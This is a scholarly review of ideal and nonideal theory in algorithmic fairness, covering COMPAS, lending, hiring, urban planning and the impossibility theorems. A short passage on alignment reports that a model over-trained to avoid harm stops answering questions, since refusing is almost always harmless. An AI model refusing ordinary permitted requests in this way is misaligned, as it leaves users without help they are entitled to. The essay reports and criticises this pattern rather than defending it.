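- Partial compliance: assume that some people will not do what justice requires. Suppose that ten employers should each hire five people from a disadvantaged group, and five of the employers refuse. The political theorist Richard North describes three views of what the others then owe. They must still hire five people each, or they must hire ten each to make up the shortfall, or they no longer have to hire any.

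Sahlgren concludes that these approaches complement the ideal one. He follows the philosophers Alan Hamlin and Zofia Stemplowska, who separate the study of what fairness and other values are from the design of institutions that realise them. Complaints about impracticality apply only to design, where approaches range from more to less ideal. A researcher can isolate what a criterion does by assuming accurate data and honest users, but a bank needs to know what happens when those assumptions fail. Sahlgren suggests testing each remedy under several sets of assumptions, because one may reduce a gap a little in most conditions while another removes it in only a few.

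This division of labour is a good reply to the charge that ideals are impractical, but a weaker one to Mills. He thought that a false picture of society affects what theorists notice, and this could happen while they are still working out what fairness is.

### How practitioners work

In *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML*, Mothilal, Guha and Ahmed (2024) looked for both kinds of theorising in developers' daily work. In the summer of 2023 they interviewed 22 data scientists, engineers and others with technical jobs in machine learning. The participants, 14 of them in the Global South, came from ten countries and worked in seven fields, including public health, farming and finance.

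Sixteen of the 22 focused on applying fairness metrics and often didn't ask whether machine learning suited the problem. Only three said they carefully considered the ethical implications of each modelling step. But many also worked in nonideal ways without calling them that. Twelve diagnosed and tried to correct specific defects, and eight judged their work by whether it solved a current problem rather than by an ideal standard. They seldom documented this nonideal work, so colleagues couldn't check it or learn from it.

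Their working conditions explain some of this. Eight participants received data from government bodies and had little control over how it was collected. One engineer described relabelling people's records to satisfy a fairness technique "without actually knowing if that is okay". Seventeen said their bosses weren't available to hear about technical choices that could affect fairness. A team leader in public health said speed mattered even more than responsibility, because governments wouldn't wait long for a model.

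The interviews also show a risk in working from what is available. A government told one team to distribute a resource equitably without explaining what that meant. The team considered timely delivery, geographical spread and the representation of different communities, and looked for a definition whose data problems it could fix. That was practical, but a community could lose its claim to the resource because it is missing from the records.

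The counts are rough, because ideal and nonideal reasoning are hard to tell apart. One participant would deploy a model that found a smaller share of true cases among women than among men, if it beat the existing process for both. Mothilal and colleagues attribute this view to idealised thinking about values, but Sahlgren would call it comparativist and therefore nonideal.

Mothilal and colleagues propose that developers keep a record linking defects in the data to the steps taken to correct them, the assumptions behind those steps, the goals achieved and the values those goals are meant to serve. One participant's team had to decide which areas most needed roads, and four or five people drew the boundaries of settlements on satellite images by hand. With a record of the assumptions behind those boundaries, officials would have known that people living just outside them might get no road.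 However, the method starts with faults in data, and a data set can be complete and accurate and still describe an unjust society. Anderson starts with people's complaints instead.

### Studying institutions instead of algorithms

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) goes further. He argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including the staff who use a model and the people they decide about, rather than of the algorithm alone. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, courts could still use it to jail people for crimes they had not committed, and defendants would still find its scores hard to challenge.

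Narayanan judges the field by its results and finds few cases in which treating a problem as discrimination led to an adequate remedy. Hiring software is one of his examples. Vendors advertise that their products passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video interview tool gave an applicant a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. If a bookshelf raised scores equally for men and women, the tool could still pass a bias audit. Narayanan calls a fairness correction to such tools "a bandage for a bandage" because he thinks employers use them partly to avoid admitting that they don't know how to hire well.

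Narayanan wants researchers to ask how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies". He uses "bureaucracy" neutrally for any organisation, public or private, in which senior people make policy and front-line staff apply it. Designing one is difficult partly because officials usually find out what they value by choosing between specific policies, as the political scientist Charles Lindblom observed in 1959, while designers must give a model an explicit goal in advance. Narayanan reports that when organ transplant services adopted algorithms, utilitarian aims such as saving the most lives came to outweigh other considerations, apparently with little public debate.

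He gives several examples of the empirical work he has in mind:

- When Kentucky introduced a risk tool for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. Megan Stevenson found that the tool itself was not to blame. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed cities did, while Black and white defendants in the same county gained about equally.
- Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. From the answers they concluded that no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention before trial.
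- Juan Carlos Perdomo showed that under certain conditions a welfare programme does more good by helping more people than by predicting need more accurately. Suppose a programme has £1 million for grants of £1,000. If it spends £100,000 on a model that picks people in real need 80% of the time, it reaches 720 of them. A free rule of thumb that is right 75% of the time reaches 750.

The Kentucky study is the best evidence for Narayanan's position, since no test of the tool's scores could have explained the result. But Stevenson still compared Black and white defendants, using what happened to them instead of how the tool scored them. Narayanan accepts metrics as diagnostics and objects mainly to treating them as constraints that a system must satisfy.

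Narayanan's claim that fairness definitions are of "minimal relevance" to hard cases is less convincing. In 2016 journalists found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Narayanan calls Amazon's policy unjust, but says that democratic politics, not scholarship, should settle how much of the disparity Amazon must remove. He notes that redistribution is unpopular with Americans and concludes that scholars should try to change public opinion. To do that, they would have to explain what fairness requires of Amazon.

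### Lessons from urban planning

Researchers who want to make fairness a matter of public argument can learn from urban planning, which has tried this. After the Second World War, American planners used systems analysis and numerical targets to redesign cities, and local governments demolished whole neighbourhoods and displaced low-income residents of colour. In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that planners face "wicked problems", which people can't define in an agreed way or solve for good. Housing is an example, because some people blame high rents on zoning and others on a lack of public housing.

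Gosciak, Levy and Koenecke (2026), in *A Critical Pragmatism Approach for Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that choosing a fair algorithm is a wicked problem too. They borrow critical pragmatism, the planning theorist John Forester's approach to resolving conflicts while paying attention to who has power. They make four recommendations:

- Reflect while acting. Developers try one way of framing the problem, see what happens and revise it. A school district could simulate several rules for assigning pupils to schools.
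- Hold public meetings in which opponents talk to one another, instead of interviewing each group separately.
- Listen critically and negotiate creatively. Activists who record killings of women wanted to spend less time reading violent news reports, but didn't want software to define which killings counted. They and the researchers agreed on a system that sends likely reports by email and leaves the decision to the activists.
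- Share detailed first-hand accounts of practice, including the struggles, so that others can learn from them.

Their most encouraging evidence comes from School District 15 in Brooklyn. A working group held workshops for families and teachers and provided food, childcare, transit passes and translation. The district then replaced selective admissions with a lottery that gave priority to low-income pupils. It had been the second most segregated of New York City's 32 districts, and by the 2022–23 school year it ranked 19th. The plan did not concern an algorithm, and the ranking doesn't show whether the lottery would have worked as well without the workshops. Calling the plan a success also requires agreeing that less segregation is an improvement.

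Critics of this style of planning say it neglects structural power, assumes planners are neutral and benevolent, and treats consensus as desirable. Gosciak and colleagues report these criticisms and expect their recommendations to work best when the parties have at least some commitment to fairness. That is a serious limit in mortgage lending, one of their cases. They suggest that if lenders and community groups had met, credit scores might have included rent payments sooner, but a bank that opposed the change could have attended every meeting without agreeing to it.

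### AI alignment as nonideal practice

Pattison claims that the nonideal method already works on a large scale in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. The main technique he discusses is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people, or other AI models, choose the better or less harmful of two answers from a chatbot. Developers train a second model to predict these choices and use its predictions to adjust the chatbot.

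Pattison gives four reasons to call this nonideal. Evaluators compare a model's answers with one another, not with a perfect answer. Developers correct failures as they appear. Their policies mostly list what a model must not do, such as produce hate speech. They also expect to revise their methods and rules. He contrasts this with earlier work on fairness metrics, in which researchers began with an ideal and sometimes harmed the people they meant to help.

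His March 2025 description is accurate about the comparisons, but the technique doesn't show that developers can do without positive aims. Pattison reports that a model trained too long to avoid harm stops answering questions, because a refusal is almost always harmless. He takes this as evidence that training reduces harm rather than pursuing an ideal of justice. It also shows why developers need to value something besides avoiding harm, in this case usefulness. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had meanwhile begun to train models on written principles, and a set it gathered from the public included a duty to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Pattison correctly replies that a list of principles is not a theory of perfect justice. He accepts that ideal theory may become relevant again for positive duties, long-term planning and alignment across cultures.

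### Recognising injustice without an ideal

The main difficulty for the nonideal position is that people seem to need some idea of justice before they can call anything unjust. For example, measuring a gap in approval rates does not establish that the gap is unjust; someone also has to explain why it is wrong.

Anderson answers that people can recognise a problem before they know what would be best. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan includes it among cases in which authorities relied on faulty data and gave people no real chance to appeal. A libertarian, a follower of Rawls and a supporter of Ubuntu could all condemn such treatment, although they would describe a just society differently. Pattison compares injustice to a deep pit with several ways out, where people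 at the bottom can tell which way is up without agreeing on where they would like to live after they leave.

Supporters of this answer can accept that they use a standard. Sahlgren says that even a nonideal theory needs at least a partial account of justice or injustice, and that comparing two models requires some measure of which is better. "Nobody should lose a benefit without a chance to reply" is such a partial standard. It is enough to condemn the Dutch system without specifying how a perfect welfare office would work. Anderson would add that the standard can be revised. If appeals took so long that families went hungry, officials might replace it with a rule that payments continue until the appeal is over.

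This answer seems sufficient for clear wrongs that someone notices. But people who never see a housing advertisement don't know they have anything to complain about, and no defendant in Broward County could have worked out COMPAS's error rates from their own case. Auditors can find such wrongs by comparing groups. Fazelpour and Lipton accept this use of metrics, as a sign that something needs investigation.

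The answer is less complete when people disagree about what counts as a wrong. A Dalit student may complain that caste kept her out of an Indian college that has no quota for Dalits. If the college introduces one, an applicant with higher marks may complain that he was passed over. Research into why so few Dalits finish school could support her complaint without refuting his.

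## The case for ideal theory

People who start from complaints of injustice still have to decide which complaints are justified, as the dispute over caste quotas shows. Defenders of ideal theory therefore argue that researchers should state vague ideals of fairness more exactly and look for broader alternatives to narrow ones.

### Stewart's ideals program

An auditor tests a criterion such as calibration on one grouping of people at a time, for example by race. Stewart proposes to judge each criterion by its ideal, which is what follows when the criterion holds for every possible grouping. Most of these groupings, such as people with an even or odd number of letters in their names, are of no interest to anyone. But if a criterion holds for all of them, no group can complain of unfairness as that criterion defines it.

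His six-person example shows why the number of groupings matters. The three Black people each have a score of 2/3 and the three white people each have a score of 1/3, and these scores are calibrated by race. If the three people who reoffend are men and the other three are women, the scores are not calibrated by sex, because one woman has a score of 2/3 although no woman reoffends.

One possible grouping puts each person in a group of their own, and it is enough to reveal what each criterion's ideal requires:

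- Calibration makes scores match the share of people who reoffend. In a group of one, that share can only be 0 or 1, so the score must be 1 for a person who reoffends and 0 for a person who doesn't. Stewart calls this "perfection".
- Equalized odds, applied to scores, makes the average score for each outcome equal across groups. In a group of one, the average is just that person's score, so everyone with the same outcome must have the same score. Stewart calls this "perfect non-discrimination".
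- Sufficiency, which Stewart calls predictive equity, makes a score mean the same reoffending rate in every group. If two people share a score and only one reoffends, their groups of one have rates of 1 and 0. People with different outcomes must therefore have different scores, which Stewart calls "perfect distinction".

The reasoning also works in reverse. For instance, if every score is perfect, then in any group everyone who scores 1 reoffends and nobody who scores 0 does, so the scores are calibrated for that group.

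Perfection is the strongest of these ideals. It implies perfect non-discrimination, because it gives everyone who reoffends a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. Perfect non-discrimination implies perfect distinction, as long as people don't all have the same score. This order is hard to foresee from the criteria. The ideal of equalized odds is strictly weaker than the ideal of calibration, even though neither criterion implies the other.

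Stewart thinks perfection is clearly enough for fair assessment, but the weaker ideals of perfect non-discrimination and perfect distinction are not. A court would achieve perfect non-discrimination if it gave a risk score of 0.2 to everyone who would reoffend and 0.8 to everyone else. It would achieve perfect distinction if it gave each defendant a different score, with all the highest scores going to members of one race.

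### What a criterion's ideal can show

Stewart considers but abandons the idea of testing criteria one by one and rejecting any whose ideal is not compelling. If calibration is necessary for fairness, then so is everything it implies, including trivial conditions such as making forecasts at all. Several criteria with weak ideals might also have a good ideal when combined.

He is more confident about testing complete accounts of fairness. Suppose someone claims that equalized odds and sufficiency together make a risk tool fair. If both hold for every grouping, the court with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 still passes, so the account must be missing something. But a good ideal doesn't prove that an account is complete. Calibration's ideal is perfection, yet scores calibrated by race can still amount to a racial profile, as in the six-person example.

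Stewart compares this test to one in Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how people should revise their beliefs as evidence comes in. Open-minded people who follow a sound method should end up agreeing if they have unlimited evidence. Nobody has unlimited evidence, but a method that failed to produce agreement even under that condition would be suspect.

One objection, in the spirit of Sen, is that a good standard for imperfect conditions may have to aim at something other than perfection. Stewart replies that Sen's objection was about ideal societies, which may have little to do with the choices people actually face, whereas Stewart's ideals come from the criteria that auditors apply to actual groups. He admits that this reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

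He thinks the safest use of an ideal is as one consideration among several, for example to break a tie. His case study is Eva's base rate tracking, which requires the difference between average score and base rate to be the same for every group. Eva pointed out that one could compare ratios instead, so that each group's average score is the same multiple of its base rate.

The two versions can give different results. Suppose the scores in the six-person example rise to 5/6 for the Black people and 1/2 for the white people. Each average is then 1/6 above its group's base rate, which satisfies the difference version. But the Black average is 1.25 times the group's base rate and the white average is 1.5 times, which violates the ratio version. Both versions conflict with equalized odds in the same way, and Eva's reasons for the criterion support them equally.

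But their ideals differ. In a group of one, the difference between average score and base rate is the person's score minus their outcome, which is 1 if they reoffended and 0 if they didn't. The difference version requires this number to be the same for everyone. It must be zero, because a positive number would require a score above 1 for anyone who reoffended, and a negative number would require a score below 0 for anyone who didn't. Every score therefore equals the person's outcome. Stewart also proves an approximate form of this result: if the differences for any two groups in any grouping are within 0.05 of each other, every score is within 0.05 of the person's outcome.

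The ratio version permits much more. Take two people who will repay a loan and one who won't. If each repayer is treated as a group of one, the two must have the same score, r. Now suppose one group contains one repayer and another contains the other two people. The first group's ratio is r. If the person who won't repay has score s, the second group has an average score of (r + s)/2 and a base rate of 1/2, so its ratio is r + s. The ratios match only if s is 0. The ideal therefore requires everyone who won't repay to score 0 and everyone who will repay to have the same score, but that score can be anything. A lender could give all the repayers 0.01 and refuse them all by setting its cutoff at 0.5.

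Stewart counts this in favour of the difference version, without calling it conclusive. It is a weak reason for an auditor who tests only one grouping, such as race. For that grouping, the difference version lets a lender raise every group's average by the same amount, and the ratio version lets it halve every group's average. The ideals differ because the scale stops at 1, so a lender that starts from perfect scores can halve them all but can't raise them all. That seems to be a fact about arithmetic, and it is unclear why it should bear on how a lender treats two races.

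### Whether every grouping matters

A referee for Stewart's paper objected that only some groupings, such as race and sex, are relevant to fairness, so an ideal should cover only those. Stewart has three replies. He claims only that his notion of an ideal is sensible, and he welcomes others. He doubts that a narrower notion would be as informative, because people could put any groupings on the list, and if they listed only one grouping, the "ideal" would often be no more than the original criterion. He also thinks that lists of relevant groups leave out too much. Suppose two risk tools satisfy a criterion for every grouping on the official list, but only one of them also satisfies it for rural and urban people. The tool that does seems fairer, even if non-discrimination clauses rarely mention where people live.

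The rural example is convincing, but it doesn't show that every grouping matters. If loan applicants were grouped by whether they would repay, statistical parity would require the lender to approve repayers and defaulters at the same rate. If each applicant counted as a group, the lender would have to treat everyone identically. Few supporters of statistical parity would accept parity for every grouping as their ideal. Many want equal approval rates for particular groups because past injustice has held those groups back, and they wouldn't consider a lender fairer for extending parity to defaulters.

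Stewart's method therefore suits criteria whose purpose applies to any group. Calibration is one, because an inaccurate score is a defect no matter who receives it. A criterion meant to repair a particular injustice first requires an explanation of which groups it should cover, which the method can't provide.

### The theory of ideals

Values can also conflict, and a researcher who wants better ideals has to deal with those conflicts. In *Theory, Ideal Theory and the Theory of Ideals*, Hamlin and Stemplowska (2012) use the term "theory of ideals" for the work of clarifying what each ideal is and how to trade one off against another. They keep this work separate from the design of institutions.

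The hospital example shows what such a theory could add. The two groups have equal numbers of cancers, and for every 100 cancers in each group, model M finds eight fewer than model K in group A and six more in group B. M is the better choice only if the hospital gives finding a cancer in group B more than one and a third times the weight of finding one in group A. Before anyone knew which models the hospital could build, people could discuss whether being worse off justifies that much extra weight.

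This is a good answer to Sen's complaint that a picture of perfection doesn't help people choose between real options. The hospital needs to know how much detection in each group matters, and it can work that out without describing a perfect hospital. But this supports studying ideals more than Rawls's method of describing a just society first. People may also still disagree about the weight, since a utilitarian would set it at one and a strong egalitarian much higher.

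### Whether nonideal theory protects the status quo

Mills charged that ideal theory is an ideology, meaning that it distorts people's view of society in a way that helps maintain oppression. Walters, in *Non-ideal Theory as Ideology*, directs the same charge at nonideal theorists who consider only feasible, step-by-step reforms, arguing that they rule out more radical possibilities "by methodological fiat", before anyone has argued against them.

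An ideology needn't involve prejudiced beliefs. Walters gives the example of a committee that plans a subway without a lift. Its members have nothing against disabled people, but they picture passengers like themselves.

The main example is domination at work, where some employers deny workers adequate toilet breaks or pressure them to support a political candidate. Elizabeth Anderson, whose nonideal approach Fazelpour and Lipton adopt, recommends making it easier to leave a job, setting legal limits on employers, establishing constitutional rights at work, and giving workers a say in how firms operate. A government could introduce all of these gradually within a market economy. A radical who thinks capitalism itself causes the domination would object that the method never allows this diagnosis to be considered.

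Walters largely agrees with Anderson's remedies and doesn't claim that the radical is right. Walters argues that reformers can't be sure their method never leads them to overlook a better option, so they should check whether it does. Walters also cites Matthew Adams's argument that the recent suspicion of ideal theory comes partly from universities run like businesses, whose managers want research to have a measurable impact.

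Walters's argument applies to some nonideal work on algorithms. A lender that compares a model with its own loan officers has chosen both options. Even a careful comparison between them leaves out the view that access to housing shouldn't depend on private credit.

But the argument doesn't apply to nonideal theory as a whole. A theorist can assume that many people will behave unjustly and still propose drastic change. Green, for example, starts from actual injustice and recommends jailing far fewer people. Sahlgren's transitional approach keeps a distant ideal as its target. Walters does show that a researcher should say who drew up the list of options and what they left off it.

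Walters then applies the criticism to the debate itself. Philosophers who think they must settle the right method first can put off questions of justice indefinitely, and they flatter themselves that social change depends on their work. Social change often comes first, as when the civil rights movement led philosophers to change their theories. Walters recommends moving back and forth between ideal and nonideal thinking without a rule for when to switch, and admits that the paper, as part of the same debate, may be open to its own criticism.

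### Ideal theory from African philosophy

Critics often associate ideal theory with privileged white philosophers such as Rawls. In *Uncommon Features*, Táíwò (2022) gives the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu as a counterexample. Wiredu defended "consensual democracy", a system without competing parties in which representatives deliberate until they agree. He drew on precolonial traditions, especially those of the Ashanti in what is now Ghana, and considered whether minorities would fare better under consensus than under party competition.

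Táíwò classes Wiredu's account as ideal theory because it describes the best form of African democracy in general and doesn't analyse any particular country. It omits the history of Hutu and Tutsi relations in Rwanda, for instance. Wiredu knew how complicated such histories were, but he wrote for a whole continent, and a theory tied to Rwanda's history would have been little use in Togo. Anti-colonial activists of the 1960s and 1970s likewise discussed the abstract rules of a new world order while fighting for independence.

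Wiredu was arguably responding to the failure of the political systems that colonial powers left behind. His theory might therefore count as nonideal on Anderson's account, which treats ideals as proposed solutions to problems. Either way, his work is good evidence that thinking about an ideal can serve people who have suffered injustice.

Critics of ideal theory often use the philosopher Onora O'Neill's distinction between abstraction, which leaves something out, and idealisation, which adds something false. Mills considered it acceptable to leave details out, but not to assume away oppression. Táíwò's more general defence of ideal theory is that leaving something out of a theory does not by itself assert anything about the world. On this view, a theory is a kind of model, and people make claims with a model only when they draw conclusions from it.

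The conclusions a model can justify depend on its purpose. Táíwò distinguishes four purposes: describing the world, predicting what will happen, guiding action, and understanding what to aim for. Only a model meant to describe the world has to resemble it closely. For example, physicists can predict how a fluid will flow by using a model in which particles move along a grid of hexagons, although no real molecule moves that way.

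The philosopher Leif Hancox-Li, on whom Táíwò relies, makes a similar point about models of injustice. Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor devised a game in which players from a majority and a minority repeatedly bargain over joint work and adopt whatever strategies have paid off. Majority players come to demand more from minority players, who come to prefer working with one another or not collaborating at all. Similarly, women in several academic fields tend to collaborate with other women. But the players learn only from the game, while real women have learned about gender since childhood. Hancox-Li finds it hard to decide whether the model simply omits childhood or falsely represents it as having no influence. If every such omission counts as a falsehood, then every model in social science idealises in the way Mills condemned.

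Distinguishing a model from the conclusions people draw from it is useful in fairness research. For example, the proof that calibration and equal error rates conflict treats each person's outcome as known. This doesn't imply that arrest records are accurate, and an auditor makes a mistake only by assuming that they are.

The defence is less successful against the charge that ideal theory directs attention away from injustice. Even if a model has no flaws, the researchers who use it can neglect everything it omits. Táíwò suggests that this neglect arises instead because academic philosophy selects people who are unlikely to study oppression and who also happen to like ideal theory. If so, giving up ideal theory wouldn't make them study oppression. That is possible, but neither Mills nor Táíwò offers data to show which explanation is correct.

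### Wright's just society as a standard for algorithms

Balch (2024), in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, makes one of the most explicit attempts to judge algorithms by an ideal of a just society. The ideal comes from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, whose method for choosing between reforms Green also uses. Wright held that a just society meets three principles: equality, democracy and sustainability. Balch applies them to "algorithmic activity", which covers how people research, develop, train and deploy algorithms, and finds that it fails all three:

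- It is unequal, because it perpetuates bias against vulnerable groups.
- It is undemocratic, because the people affected often know nothing about an algorithm, or even that it exists.
- It is unsustainable, because it doesn't ensure that future generations will have at least equal access to social, economic and environmental resources.

To explain these failures, Balch uses Wright's distinction between three kinds of power. State power is the ability to make and enforce rules, economic power is control over resources, and social power is the ability to organise people for voluntary joint action. In Wright's ideal, social power directs the other two. Balch argues that economic power now dominates algorithmic activity, because large technology companies own the most powerful hardware, fund research and hire the leading researchers. Even free software offers limited independence from these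 companies, since Meta and Google maintain or fund two of the main machine learning libraries.

Balch concludes that adjusting algorithms to satisfy fairness metrics is important but can't be enough, because it doesn't change who has control. Wright described three ways to change who has power: extending popular control through existing institutions such as the state, building alternatives at the edges of the system, and dismantling the system and replacing it. He thought they worked best in combination. Balch places fairness metrics in the first category.

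This ideal covers much that parity criteria leave out, including who decides whether to build a system. But the diagnosis is too general. The Dutch welfare system that falsely accused people of fraud was a government project, so economic power can't be the main cause in every case. The principles can also conflict. If a community voted for a risk tool that was harsher on a minority, social power would be in control, but the result would be unequal. Balch doesn't provide a way to decide which principle should take priority.

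### Whether better theory makes ideals both precise and broad

Stewart's method makes ideals more precise but hardly broadens them, since all the ideals he derives concern the relation between people's scores and their outcomes. Even perfection, the strongest of them, is open to Green's objection that courts using a flawless risk tool would still jail Black defendants at a higher rate. Perfect scores also wouldn't give a prisoner a hearing or prevent a translation tool from producing text that demeans women.

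The method broadens the field's ideals in one respect. Critics complain that nearly all of them are comparative, but perfection is not, because a single prisoner can object that his score is wrong without comparing it with anyone else's. A judge who gave every prisoner the same high risk score and refused them all parole would satisfy equalized odds, under which equal scores for everyone count as perfect non-discrimination. The judge would fail calibration, however, so a lawyer could start from one of the field's own criteria to explain what the judge did wrong.

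Wright's principles, by contrast, extend to ownership, participation and future generations, but a hospital could not use them to choose between models K and M. It could cite "equality" in favour of M, because M helps the worse-served group more, or in favour of model L, because L finds 70% of cancers in both groups.

A theory of ideals could in principle be both broad and precise, since researchers can add any value and then work out how much it matters. But the theory doesn't identify the values they have overlooked. Wiredu's ideal is African because he began with African traditions, and someone who began with other traditions would have reached a different ideal by the same method. People often discover a missing value through a complaint, like that of the blind passenger whose ride-hailing app gave him no way to report a driver. Ideal theory can then help researchers state exactly what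 the company owed him and how to weigh that against its other duties.

### Dropping the terms

Since the same researcher may need both kinds of theory, some philosophers doubt that the labels are useful. Slank (2012) criticised the distinction in *The Pernicious Influence of the Ideal/Nonideal Distinction in Political Philosophy*. In *Conceptual Ethics and The Categories of “Ideal Theory” and “Non-Ideal Theory”*, McPherson and Plunkett (2023) propose that political philosophers stop using the terms.

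The term "ideal theory" has acquired several meanings. Rawls meant theory that assumes full compliance and favourable circumstances. Others mean theory that ignores what is feasible, describes a final goal, or recommends things that people can't achieve from where they are. Anderson's definition depends on whether experience can count against an ideal. A theory can be ideal in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a theorist could ignore feasibility and still assume that many people break the rules.

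McPherson and Plunkett also argue that no single definition of "ideal theory" would be worth adopting. Theorists simplify different things, to different degrees and for different reasons, and an assumption that helps with one question can be harmful in another. In an example they borrow from the philosopher David Enoch, the speed limit that would be best if every driver obeyed it could be disastrous given how people actually drive. A shared label encourages readers to think an objection to one simplification counts against them all. Reforming the terms would require wide agreement, but anyone can stop using them without waiting for others and benefit immediately.

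They don't object to simplifying, or to describing a perfectly just society. They want authors to state which features of the world they have simplified, how much, and why. Several works on fairness that someone might call "ideal" look quite different under this treatment:

| Work | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Rawls's theory of justice | Nearly everyone complies, and circumstances are favourable |
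| Stewart's ideals program | A criterion holds for every possible grouping |
| Leininger and colleagues' fair world | Group has no effect on the outcome, directly or indirectly |
| An audit of COMPAS's error rates | Records of reoffending are accurate |

Evidence about police bias could show that the last assumption is false and that the audit's results are unreliable. Such evidence would not affect Stewart's argument, because he doesn't claim that any actual tool treats every group fairly. Mills's complaint about ignoring past injustice applies to Rawls more directly than to Leininger and colleagues, who adjust their data because they think past discrimination has distorted it.

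The terms do help readers find a large body of related work, and McPherson and Plunkett grant that familiarity is a small reason to keep them. Fairness researchers could keep the terms for that purpose and still follow the advice. A lender that reports equal error rates would also state that it treated its repayment records as accurate, and explain how it checked them.

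## Does it count against an ideal that it cannot be met?

Many ideals of fairness cannot be met. Stewart derives from calibration the ideal that a lender score everyone perfectly, which no lender can do. A lender whose scores are imperfect also cannot satisfy both equalized odds and sufficiency when groups have different base rates, and many researchers have concluded that the two together are an unattainable ideal. Whether they should give up that ideal depends on why it cannot be met and for how long.

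### Feasible now and feasible later

Sahlgren addresses this question in *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024), using the concept of feasibility from political philosophy. A goal is feasible if people have a realistic prospect of achieving it. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, are permanent. Soft constraints, such as customs, institutions, costs and people's motives, make achieving a goal less likely, but people can change them. For example, tax evasion might defeat a plan to redistribute wealth, but a government can reduce evasion.

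An imperfect predictor logically can't satisfy both criteria when base rates differ, but no law of logic or nature makes rural borrowers default more often than city ones. Sahlgren therefore distinguishes what is feasible at a given time ("synchronic" feasibility) from what is feasible over time, when people can first change the conditions ("diachronic" feasibility). He is cautiously optimistic that collective efforts could make both criteria achievable by removing the inequalities that feed into particular decisions.

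Take the lender that approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both the city and the countryside. Suppose that rural incomes slowly catch up over 30 years, while the model's error rates stay the same:

| | Applicants who would repay | Approval rate | Approved applicants who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, now | 20 of 100 | 32% | 50% |
| Rural, after 10 years | 30 of 100 | 38% | 63% |
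| Rural, after 20 years | 40 of 100 | 44% | 73% |
| Rural, after 30 years | 50 of 100 | 50% | 80% |
| City, throughout | 50 of 100 | 50% | 80% |

At first the lender satisfies equalized odds but not sufficiency, because its approvals are less reliable in the countryside. After 30 years it satisfies both, as well as statistical parity, although it still refuses a fifth of the people who would repay.

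Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three criteria but don't guarantee it. In Hedden's coin example, the two rooms had equal base rates, but the algorithm still violated nearly every criterion. Base rates could also become equal because one group's situation got worse. If city incomes collapsed until only 20 of 100 city applicants could repay, the lender would satisfy all three criteria, but some people would be worse off and no one would be better off.

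Base rates also have to converge in the world, not just in the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalise the rates. The usual metrics seemed to show parity, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%.

Sahlgren thinks convergence is most feasible in restricted, local settings. A national credit model has to cover both farm workers with seasonal incomes and office workers with steady ones. A credit union that lends only to nurses might find that its rural and city members already repay equally often.

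### Who could make the base rates converge

Fazelpour and Lipton read the impossibility theorems as showing only that one decision-maker can't end every disparity at once, because it controls its predictions but not the base rates. They call the theorems a "frank confirmation" that we don't live in an ideal world.

That addition goes too far, because the theorems apply whenever base rates differ, for whatever reason. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, mostly for biological reasons, so the same conflict would arise for a screening tool even in a perfectly just society. Sahlgren's optimism is limited in the same way, since it applies only to differences that collective action could remove.

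A decision-maker may also influence the outcome, if people respond to its decisions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that the theorems treat each group's behaviour as fixed, and instead models it as a choice people make partly in response to the classifier. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) use this influence to remove the conflict between criteria.

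Their main example is an employer that hires from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. More skilled workers are more likely to be productive, but the employer sees only an imperfect sign of productivity, such as performance in an interview, and hires everyone above a cutoff that may differ between groups. To decide whether to improve their skills, workers compare the cost, which can depend on their group, with the better chance of earning a wage. As new workers replace those who retire, the employer's hiring rule gradually changes the workforce.

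Somerstep and colleagues show that an employer with enough flexibility in how it remedies past inequality can steer the groups towards equal productivity. It can then satisfy statistical parity, equalized odds and sufficiency together in the long run. This result provides a mechanism for Sahlgren's argument and is consistent with Fazelpour and Lipton's reading, which rules out only an immediate end to disparity.

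The mechanism requires a decision-maker with enough power to change how people behave. A dominant employer might have it, but rural residents are unlikely to change their plans because one small bank changes its cutoff. Somerstep and colleagues also focus on the final state of the workforce and set aside the intermediate steps, which could take up someone's whole career.

### How much feasibility can settle

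In *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* (2025), Erman, Furendal and Möller welcome Sahlgren's use of the concept of feasibility but argue that its role is limited. They don't challenge his main conclusion. They accept that unequal base rates are a soft constraint, and that both criteria are usually easier to satisfy together in a local setting, but they disagree with him about how much this matters. Sahlgren answers them in *On Feasibility and Algorithmic Fairness* (2025).

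One of their doubts is that people can meet almost any demanding standard by applying it to a small enough setting, as the nurses' credit union shows. Farm workers still need loans from someone. A lender that serves everybody might make society fairer overall, even though its groups have different base rates and it therefore can't satisfy both criteria.

Erman and colleagues also find the division between "now" and "over time" too coarse, because "over time" could mean next year's data set or the distant future. Rural applicants who expect equal treatment in 10 years are in a very different position from those who expect it in 30. Anyone setting a principle for next year also has to take more of today's conditions as given than someone setting one for the distant future.

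Their most important objection is that feasibility doesn't determine what anyone ought to do. It doesn't establish which inequalities matter. Unequal base rates between men and women may well matter, but those between people with different shoe sizes probably don't. It also doesn't establish whether a lender should stop using its model in the meantime or keep it because the alternatives are less just. People might reasonably accept a little less fairness now in exchange for more later, but only a moral argument about the particular case can show whether they should.

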